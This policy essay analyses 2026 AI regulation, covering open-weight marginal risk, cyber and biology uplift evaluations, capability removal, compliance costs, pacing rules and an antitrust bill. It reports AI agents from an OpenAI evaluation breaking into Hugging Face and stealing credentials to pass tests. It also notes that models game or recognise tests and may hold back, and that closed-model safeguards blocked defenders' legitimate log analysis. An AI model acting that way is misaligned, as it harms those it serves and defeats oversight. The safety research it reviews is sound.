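Two decisions from 2026 are far enough along to test the charge more fully. One is the president's executive order, which gives the government 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the draft, after some industry officials pushed for 14. Critics of weak rules would predict this change. To prove capture, they would also need to show that testers need more than 30 days and that the officials' request, rather than the president's general dislike of regulation, caused the cut.

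The second decision favoured the other side. Soon after the July letter defending open weights, the administration exempted open-weight models from its voluntary tests. Benefit and timing are not enough to prove capture in either case. If they were, the case against the open-weight companies would be stronger than the case against Anthropic, because they got the exemption and Anthropic has yet to get its law. There may have been good reasons for the exemption, and nobody has published the exchanges between the companies and the White House that would show whether the campaign caused it.

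## Do open weights add risk, and can testing measure it?

Whether the administration had good reason to exempt open-weight models from its tests depends partly on how much danger those models add. Criminals can misuse an open-weight model, as they can most software. But they can already use search engines, textbooks, closed AI services and older open-weight models, so any judgement of a new release has to start from what they could do without it.

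### The comparison behind marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what would have happened anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

A developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes. The analyst has to estimate what attackers would otherwise have used, and that estimate can change the result completely. In an invented example, 1,000 people a year attempt some attack. Ten succeed with web searches and their own skills, and 14 would succeed with a new model's help. If no comparable model exists, publishing the weights adds four successful attacks a year. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available,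 it adds none. If the only comparable model is closed and its safeguards block three-quarters of the attackers, 11 attacks already succeed and publishing adds three. People who agree on what a model can do can therefore disagree about whether releasing it is dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues broke the comparison into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
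2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models make things worse despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open weights had made society less safe, though this didn't mean the studies were wrong.

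They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims. None of those image models needed to be anywhere near the frontier of general capability. So in 2024 the best evidence that open weights add risk concerned a harm that the testing proposals of 2026 would mostly miss, since they exempt less capable models and cover cyber, biological and alignment risks.

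Kapoor and colleagues based their judgement about security flaws on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Those assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but someone would have to recheck them for each generation of models.

The most recent attempt to apply the idea is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM open-weight models. Under the framework, an open-weight model more capable than the best closed ones would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well behind the frontier would need only a simplified check. The framework would also set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed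 ones, because developers can't add safeguards once the weights are published. It is voluntary, but it is striking that a company that publishes its weights would accept a stricter limit than its closed rivals face. The framework leaves out loss of control because Concordia AI and Z.AI found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when developers judge each release by its marginal risk, small increases can add up to a large one. If each new model adds 5% to the risk and its developer compares it only with the previous model, every release looks acceptable, yet after ten releases the risk is 63% higher. International competition makes this worse, because American and Chinese developers can each point to a nearly as capable model from the other country. A regulator can avoid the problem by also setting an absolute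 limit, or by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date instead of with the latest ones.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If open-weight models trail closed ones in capability by some months, defenders have roughly that long to prepare. Estimates of this lag have been shrinking. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the overall lag at six months to a year, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on outside data.

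General ability is only a rough guide to danger, so UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag on cyberattacks too. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that take an expert with over ten years' experience. It also ran models in simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In the simulated networks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. That makes the lag four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

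The lag in the simulated networks is less certain, because UK AISI had fewer of them and couldn't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The testers also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so they probably underestimated those models a little.

Low cost is another reason not to measure a model's danger by its ability alone. A long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help if an attack occasionally succeeds by luck, but not if it is beyond the model's ability.

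A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much the models differ in capability, because progress is uneven. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had recorded. If the lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match them between August and November. But UK AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce those jumps.

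Kimi K3 provided an early check in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models. In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in software that Chrome uses. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Another test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which the two institutes estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself once somebody had given it a way in. But the simulation had no active defenders, which real companies sometimes have.

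The institutes made this comparison with the American models' safeguards switched off, to find out the most those models could do, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks during the tests. An attacker choosing between them would compare Kimi K3 with whatever he could get out of the stronger American model before its filters or its developer stopped him. The assessment didn't measure that, so it doesn't prove that releasing Kimi K3 added little risk.

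### What a trial with novices found about biology

Nobody can measure the risk from biological weapons by running the attack and counting how often it works. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people little advantage over the internet in finding the information they would need. But laboratory work takes practical skill, so a lack of information may not be what stops most people.

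*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked by themselves, without an instructor or a written protocol, on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

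Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the models did not measurably help novices finish. The models may have helped novices get further, because the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

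Only nine people finished, so the trial can't rule out much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Within that range, AI could have lowered success, had no effect or given a fairly large benefit. The best reading is that these models gave novices modest help at most.

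The trial used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. This makes it more relevant to open weights, because an attacker who downloads a model can also run it without such filters. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months overall, they caught up with the models in the trial around the end of 2025 or early in 2026. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about the open-weight models of that time, at least when novices use them.

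The result is much weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026, open or closed. Those models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and people are getting more practice at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, they spared participants some difficulties a real attacker would face, including buying the materials and setting up a laboratory.

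The trial also can't show how much AI helps people who already have training. Zhang argues that testers should describe the attacker they have in mind before they begin, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model that is nearly useless to a student might save a trained team months. Without such a description, a reassuring result about students can seem to contradict an alarming one about professionals, even though the results concern different attackers.

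The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded, was one of the trial's two funders. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the trial. If the companies funded the trial to raise alarm and justify regulation, the results did little to help them.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the attack provided an immediate example for the open-weights letter's claim that openness improves security. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders entered through the software that processes uploaded datasets, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected them.

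To work out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face's staff had to review more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the records were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

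At first Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) connected the incident to one of its own model evaluations. The agents had been looking for information that would help them pass OpenAI's tests (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Hugging Face had help from a Chinese open-weight model against a closed laboratory's agents.

The case gives supporters of open weights good evidence of a benefit that a closed service failed to provide when it was needed. A company under attack can't wait for a supplier to approve an exception, and it may have good reasons not to send stolen passwords to anyone. The case also shows that keeping weights private doesn't keep a model under control, so the risk of an open-weight model should be compared with that of a closed model whose containment can fail.

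But no open-weight model took part in the attack, so the case can't show that misuse of open weights is rare or mild. GLM-5.2 was useful because it didn't refuse to process attack code, which would help an attacker too. When UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the models' safeguards were barely an obstacle. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, the break-in is partly an argument for safeguards that a developer can enforce, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so.

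Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Commercial suppliers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance for a version with fewer filters. That would have let Hugging Face's staff do the analysis, but they would still have had to send the credentials outside the company. The case would count against a test so strict that GLM-5.2 failed it, but not against pre-deployment testing in general, because GLM-5.2 would have been just as useful in July if it had passed a test before its release in June.

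One incident can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more in general. Zhang argues that attackers do, because they need only one way in while defenders have to guard every one. He also argues that AI's unreliability hurts defenders more, because they can't yet trust it inside the systems that most need protection, whereas an attacker who fails can often try again. He cites an early poll of experts suggesting that attackers may have the advantage, at least for now. Kapoor and colleagues were more optimistic in 2024, pointing out that defenders have better access to their own systems and can use AI to search them for flaws and watch for signs of an attack.

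If defenders can use a powerful closed model for several months before attackers have anything similar, they can find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. UK AISI therefore describes this lag as a preparation window. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded in Import AI (2026) that the balance between offence and defence was about to change because the window was getting shorter. But a shorter window is only a problem if defenders are still using it. A hospital that takes a year to install security updates, for example, would benefit little from a window of either four or ten months.

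The claim that broad access helps defenders is much easier to believe about cybersecurity than about pandemics, because people's immune systems can't be patched like software. If Amodei is right that a defence against an engineered virus takes years, a lead of a few months makes little difference, and a dangerous capability would be dangerous whenever it became public. A single rule for both fields could easily be too strict for cybersecurity or too lax for biology.

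### Testing the model an attacker would have

A fair test measures an open-weight model without its safeguards, because attackers can remove them. A test of the model as released would mostly measure how reliably it refuses harmful requests. Few attackers need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves because, as Concordia AI and Z.AI point out, one capable team can do it and publish the result for anyone to download.

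OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss is the fullest public example of a worst-case test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could do a lot of extra training but not build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as good as possible at biology or cybersecurity.

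According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. Besides this absolute limit, OpenAI considered marginal risk by asking whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

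On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored lower than the closed model o3 on all but one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped, and none of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

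Their method overstates the risk in some ways and understates it in others. They gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, not to rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But they had limited training data and fairly simple tools, so a well-equipped attacker might have got better results from it. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent an attacker who had got round its safeguards. This was a sensible way to judge how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms, but it understates the marginal risk because it assumes every attacker could unlock o3, and some never could. The comparison with other open-weight models is better evidence that the release added little risk.

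Such results go out of date quickly. In August 2025 no model in OpenAI's study could get through a simulated network without hints. Less than a year later Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on one, though the simulations differed. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release being a clear step up, and that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High.

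Testers also need time with the model before the weights are public. Some developers already give them this time by offering the model as a paid service first. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th, which gave UK AISI and CAISI a few days to test it. Z.AI went further with GLM-5.3, letting selected security partners evaluate the model first, then widening access, and publishing the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

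### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford, the non-profit EleutherAI and UK AISI, tested the protection Sanfilippo mentions, leaving dangerous science out of the training data. The team removed texts on dangerous biology topics and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The study reports that the filtered models did as well as ordinary ones on unrelated tasks. They also still lacked the removed knowledge after the researchers tried to teach it to them through up to 10,000 rounds of further training on 300 million tokens, or fragments of text.

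That is far better than a refusal that disappears after a little retraining. But an attacker with as much money as OpenAI imagined could afford much more training than this, if he could find the texts. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to read and reason, so it may protect less as models get better at reasoning.

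Removing only some of the relevant training data may not reduce risk at all. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found no clear difference in biology. This suggests that a model can learn most of a subject from half the text.

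Another drawback of filtering is that a vaccine researcher loses the same knowledge as an attacker. A developer could train one model with the dangerous material and another without it, but training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper way in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the research by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei mentioned in July.

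They add a small extra module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, most of what it learns goes into the virology module, and when it trains on ordinary text, the rest of the model learns as usual. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of the virology knowledge. In one experiment, they used one training run in place of five to produce a model of 800 million parameters with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. With a module deleted, the model had little more knowledge of that subject than one never trained on it, and further training on malicious data did not easily bring the knowledge back.

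The method also worked better than filtering when the researchers had labels for only half the data, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet accurately. Filtering let the general model learn from unlabelled virology texts, whereas the virology module still absorbed much of the knowledge from those texts.

A developer could publish such a model's weights with the dangerous modules deleted, and offer the complete version only to laboratories it had checked. That might allow an open-weight model to pass a strict test without the developer promising to monitor its users. But the open version would be deliberately worse at some legitimate work, including the security research that open-weight supporters value.

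The research is at an early stage, and Anthropic has not used it in its products. The largest model in the experiments had five billion parameters, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. In the experiments, removal worked better in larger models when each was compared with a normal model of the same size, but larger models still had more knowledge of the removed subject in absolute terms. A regulator would care about the absolute level, because it affects how much a model could help someone make a dangerous virus.

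### What a test can miss

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A model may fail a task it could do because it is holding back, or because the testers asked badly, gave it poor tools or stopped too soon. That same month, even after extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. A law that let developers release only models proved safe would block nearly every capable model, while one that blocked only models shown to be dangerous would let some dangerous ones through.

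People also keep finding new uses for a model after its release, even though the weights stay the same. They may connect it to better tools, combine it with another model or discover a skill that the testers never looked for. Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to test again whenever they make a material change, such as giving a model new tools. That works for the developer's own changes, but the developer may not hear about improvements other people make to a published model, and a bad test result would come too late to recall the weights.

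Frontier models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some exploit loopholes in the tests, which makes a clean result in an alignment test even harder to trust. This may matter less for tests of dangerous skills if testers can retrain the model, as OpenAI did, because a model trained intensively to succeed is less likely to perform below its real ability. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that such experiments give a better idea of the worst case than questioning the model from outside. Publishing the weights lets independent researchers run these experiments too, but only after the decision to publish, which the results should have informed.

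Finally, a national rule can't compel foreign developers to wait. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it later that month. CAISI could test Kimi K3 before the weights came out because Moonshot offered it access first. The assessment came out on 23 July, giving defenders four days' notice before Moonshot's planned release date. Moonshot didn't need anyone's permission to release the weights, and TechInformed reports that it has since done so.

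## Would testing and pacing rules protect the leading companies?

A rule protects a leading company only if it burdens competitors more than it burdens that company. That depends first on who has to obey it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have already set thresholds that single out the most capable models, and a national rule with similar thresholds would apply to similar companies.

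### Whom the existing laws cover

| Law | Coverage threshold | Testing or audit duties | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments; no compulsory outside audit | No exemption |
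| New York, RAISE Act (as amended) | The same compute and revenue lines | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours; no compulsory outside audit | No exemption |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Annual audits from 2028 | Not established |
| EU AI Act | The law presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations; no revenue limit | Developers evaluate the model, including by simulated attack, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk |

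The tenfold difference in compute between the American and European lines matters a good deal for open-weight models. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, which is above the European line and below the Californian one. DeepSeek's V3, released that December, falls below both. It had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token.

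Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Alibaba have all published weights, and each has annual revenue far above $500 million. Each would have to meet California's full requirements for any model it offers there that was trained with more than 10^26 operations. A startup below the $500 million threshold that trained such a model would still have to publish a shorter transparency report. In Europe, a company such as Mistral gets no exemption for being small, though a developer may argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite the compute used to train it.

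V3 was among the best open-weight models of its time, so a compute threshold can miss a strong competitor that trains efficiently. Such misses favour followers, because later developers can usually reach a given capability with less computing power than the first to reach it. A leading company that wanted to burden its competitors would therefore choose a different measure.

The American state laws also require much less than Amodei proposes. Neither California nor New York makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is closer to his plan. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, so a company can satisfy the law with one document and follow another in practice. If he is right, California's requirements are easy to meet,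 so they do little to keep anyone out of the market and perhaps little for safety.

### What a test would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that compulsory testing costs $5 million per model. That would add 0.5% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop and 50% to the cost of one that took $10 million. It would add nothing to the cost of a model below the coverage threshold.

So the main concern is the burden on the smallest company still covered. A developer with exactly $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on one such test, which is unwelcome but unlikely to determine whether the company survives.

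A threshold based on compute alone gives smaller developers less protection. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. At the same price per operation, a run just over the European threshold of 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million, and a $5 million test would add nearly 30%. A run at the Californian threshold of 10^26 would cost about $170 million, and the test would add 3%. These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and earlier research, so the true percentages are lower. They still suggest that, without a revenue limit, the European threshold could cover developers for whom testing is a serious expense, while the Californian one mostly would not.

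Published prices cover only parts of a real test. UK AISI's longest simulated attacks cost about $85 a run with Anthropic's Opus models, so a thousand runs would cost about $85,000. Testing an open-weight model in the form an attacker would use costs more. Fully imitating the attacker OpenAI had in mind for gpt-oss would take at least $1 million of computing. Specialist staff and laboratory trials would add to the cost. A few million dollars for a thorough test is plausible, but these prices are too incomplete to support $5 million as an estimate.

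Amodei wants to let states go further than federal law, which could multiply the cost of audits. If four states each required a separate $5 million audit, a company at the revenue threshold would spend 4% of its revenue instead of 1%. The difference would be negligible for the largest laboratories. States could avoid this duplication by accepting one another's audits, and a federal law could require them to do so while leaving them free to set stricter standards.

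Delays may hurt a newcomer more than fees do. A company with a product on the market keeps earning while an agency examines its next model. A startup that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses $60 million of its investors' money over a three-month review. The leader may forgo more revenue, but the wait won't bankrupt it. The danger is greatest for a startup that trains a very large model before it has many customers, and a revenue threshold would exempt that startup. Anthropic's June framework would not always exempt it, because the framework also covers developers who spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

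### What a wait would do to the leader's advantage

Amodei's speed limit instead restricts how a company uses its new model inside its own laboratory. Suppose a leader reaches some level of capability on day 0 and a follower reaches it about four months later, a lag near the short end of UK AISI's estimates for open-weight models. Each would like to use its new model immediately to help build the next one, but the rule imposes a 90-day wait.

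| Who has to wait | Leader puts its new model to work | Follower puts its new model to work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 0 | Day 120 | 120 days |
| Only the leader | Day 90 | Day 120 | 30 days |
| Each, on reaching that capability | Day 90 | Day 210 | 120 days |

If only the leader waits, its advantage could shrink from four months to one, but if its rival waits too, both slow down and the gap stays the same.

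Which of these happens depends on wording that no legislator has written yet. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes Amodei's essay as applying the wait to a model that is "significantly more capable". If that means more capable than the best model anyone has, a follower that only catches up never has to wait. If it means more capable than a fixed level, or than the company's own previous model, the follower has to wait too.

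Anthropic's voluntary pledge matches the reading that is harder on leaders. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the pledge as covering each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Under a law with that wording, Anthropic would have to wait whenever it was ahead and could stop waiting once it fell behind, so the wording is unlikely to be meant to entrench Anthropic. Such a law would also give a leader some reason to release a series of small improvements, none of which counted as a significant advance.

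Ninety days is the most the leader could lose from one wait, because the company can keep selling the new model and can keep doing research with the old one. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old, then

days lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1/*s*)

Over a 90-day wait, the leader loses 18 days if the new model would have sped up research by a quarter, 45 days if it would have doubled the speed, and 81 days if it would have multiplied it by ten. The limit therefore slows the leader most when AI is doing most of the work, which is when Amodei most wants it to.

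There is a little evidence on the current value of *s*. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that compares AI help with no AI help, the gain from one model to the next is probably smaller than a doubling. A 90-day wait would then shorten the lead by less than 45 days at present, leaving at least two and a half months of a four-month lead.

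If the leader waits every time, the losses add up. At 45 days per generation, it would lose a 120-day lead by the third generation. The follower would then draw level or move ahead, and would start having to wait instead. A rule tied to the current frontier would therefore bring the leading companies closer together without protecting any one of them, and it would do nothing to stop a smaller company from joining them.

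Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that Claude needs six more generations once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total only 12 weeks. The 90-day waits proposed for the law would total 18 months at most, or nine months if each new model doubled the speed of research. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers did not also wait, an American waiting period could use up most or all of that lead.

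This is a strong argument against the idea that the speed limit alone protects Anthropic. But Amodei proposes it alongside export controls on chips and, as Diario TI reports, limits on China's remote access to data centres. Those measures would slow the Chinese companies whose cheap open-weight models compete with Claude, so a critic looking for protection from competition should examine them before the speed limit.

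Pacing could still suit the leaders if everyone had to wait. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies which take longer over safety do not lose ground to faster competitors, and it says its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Both companies are asking for a rule that would let them be cautious without losing their position. That is reasonable if the aim is to make everyone cautious, but such a rule would also make it harder for followers to overtake, and the company in front would benefit most.

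### What happened in other industries

Economists have measured how rules affected competition in several other fields. The effects on small firms were worse than supporters of regulation usually admit, though none of these cases closely resembles AI testing.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside technology suppliers, such as analytics and advertising companies. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Across all suppliers, these changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers. Janssen,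 Kesler and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of the apps to the law and found that half as many new apps entered the store.

The GDPR covers almost anyone who handles the personal data of people in the EU, including a student with a free app. The testing proposals exempt small companies, so they probably wouldn't cause a mass exit of startups. The finding about suppliers is more troubling, because the websites chose to drop the small ones. A bank might likewise prefer an AI model that had passed a government test to an untested one from an exempt startup, even though both were legal. The exemption would save the startup money but leave it with no certificate to show customers.

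The most common comparison is with drug regulation. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that new drugs work, in addition to proof that they are safe. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) used the earlier relation between market size and new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the change. The actual number was less than half his prediction. Critics replied that new drugs also became scarcer in countries that had not changed their laws. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas compared drug companies of different sizes and found that the rules greatly reduced innovation at small firms, while large firms lost little and gained sales because they had fewer competitors.

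Thomas's result is close to what people who allege regulatory capture expect from AI testing, and it should worry supporters of testing more than a cost estimate would. But a drug company has to run trials on patients for years, without knowing beforehand whether the drug works, while an AI developer can have most dangerous capabilities measured in weeks. If alignment tests ever required months of supervised use, AI testing would become much more like drug approval and give the same advantage to companies that can afford to wait.

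Stigler's own example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, shows that an agency with the power to refuse entry can use it to block every applicant. Senate investigators reported in 1975 that the Board had received 79 applications to start new scheduled airlines since 1950 and had granted none. Passengers paid higher fares as a result. A flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which the Board did not regulate because the route stayed within California, cost less than half as much as a flight of similar length from Boston to Washington.

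But the Board judged whether the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue at the hearing that it did not. Nobody proposes that an AI agency should judge whether the public needs another AI model. The comparison would hold if the standard for blocking a model were so vague that the agency could give almost any reason. Amodei's phrase is "unacceptable risk", and until a statute defines it, it is reasonable to worry that the agency could act as the Board did.

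### The antitrust problem of agreeing on a pace

A pace set by law raises no antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic could delay its next model on its own without antitrust risk, but if it and OpenAI agreed to delay together, a customer or competitor could sue them under the Sherman Act.

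A safety motive might not have been a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors could not justify an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition is harmful. AI companies that defended a joint delay by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

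Just Security calls antitrust fears "a central factor" deterring developers from working together on security risks or taking enough time to vet new models, although it also cites commercial pressure and personal rivalries. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that in September Amodei suggested government mediation and limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety.

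Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had already introduced a bill to do this on 23 July, together with two members of the House, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against foreign distillation. But the bill's text, the US Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, as well as share information about security risks.

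The bill has real safeguards. Before companies begin a joint delay, they must notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing of the risk and their planned restriction. If someone sues them, they must prove that they acted in good faith and that no substantial part of the action served any purpose other than addressing the risk. The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies can't prove this, or if the agreement would probably increase the overall risk.

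Some of the drafting is looser than the sponsors' description. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) calls the exemption "narrowly tailored" and says it preserves the existing protections against price-fixing and monopolisation. But the clause that rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts mentions only the exemption for sharing information, not the one for agreements to delay. An agreement on prices would probably still be illegal, because it would not limit the release of anything and could hardly have safety as its only purpose. A joint refusal to serve some class of customers is harder to judge, because it does limit the "use" of AI and the companies could describe it as a precaution.

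The definition of a covered risk also matters for open weights, because it includes the possibility that China or another designated country, or a company it controls, will steal, distil or deploy an AI system in a way that seriously threatens national security. Because anyone in China can download published weights, American laboratories could argue that the exemption covers an agreement among themselves not to publish weights. They would still have to show that safety was their only purpose, which would be awkward for companies that sell closed models. But the text does not clearly forbid such an agreement, and it would harm open-weight competition more than most of the testing proposals would.

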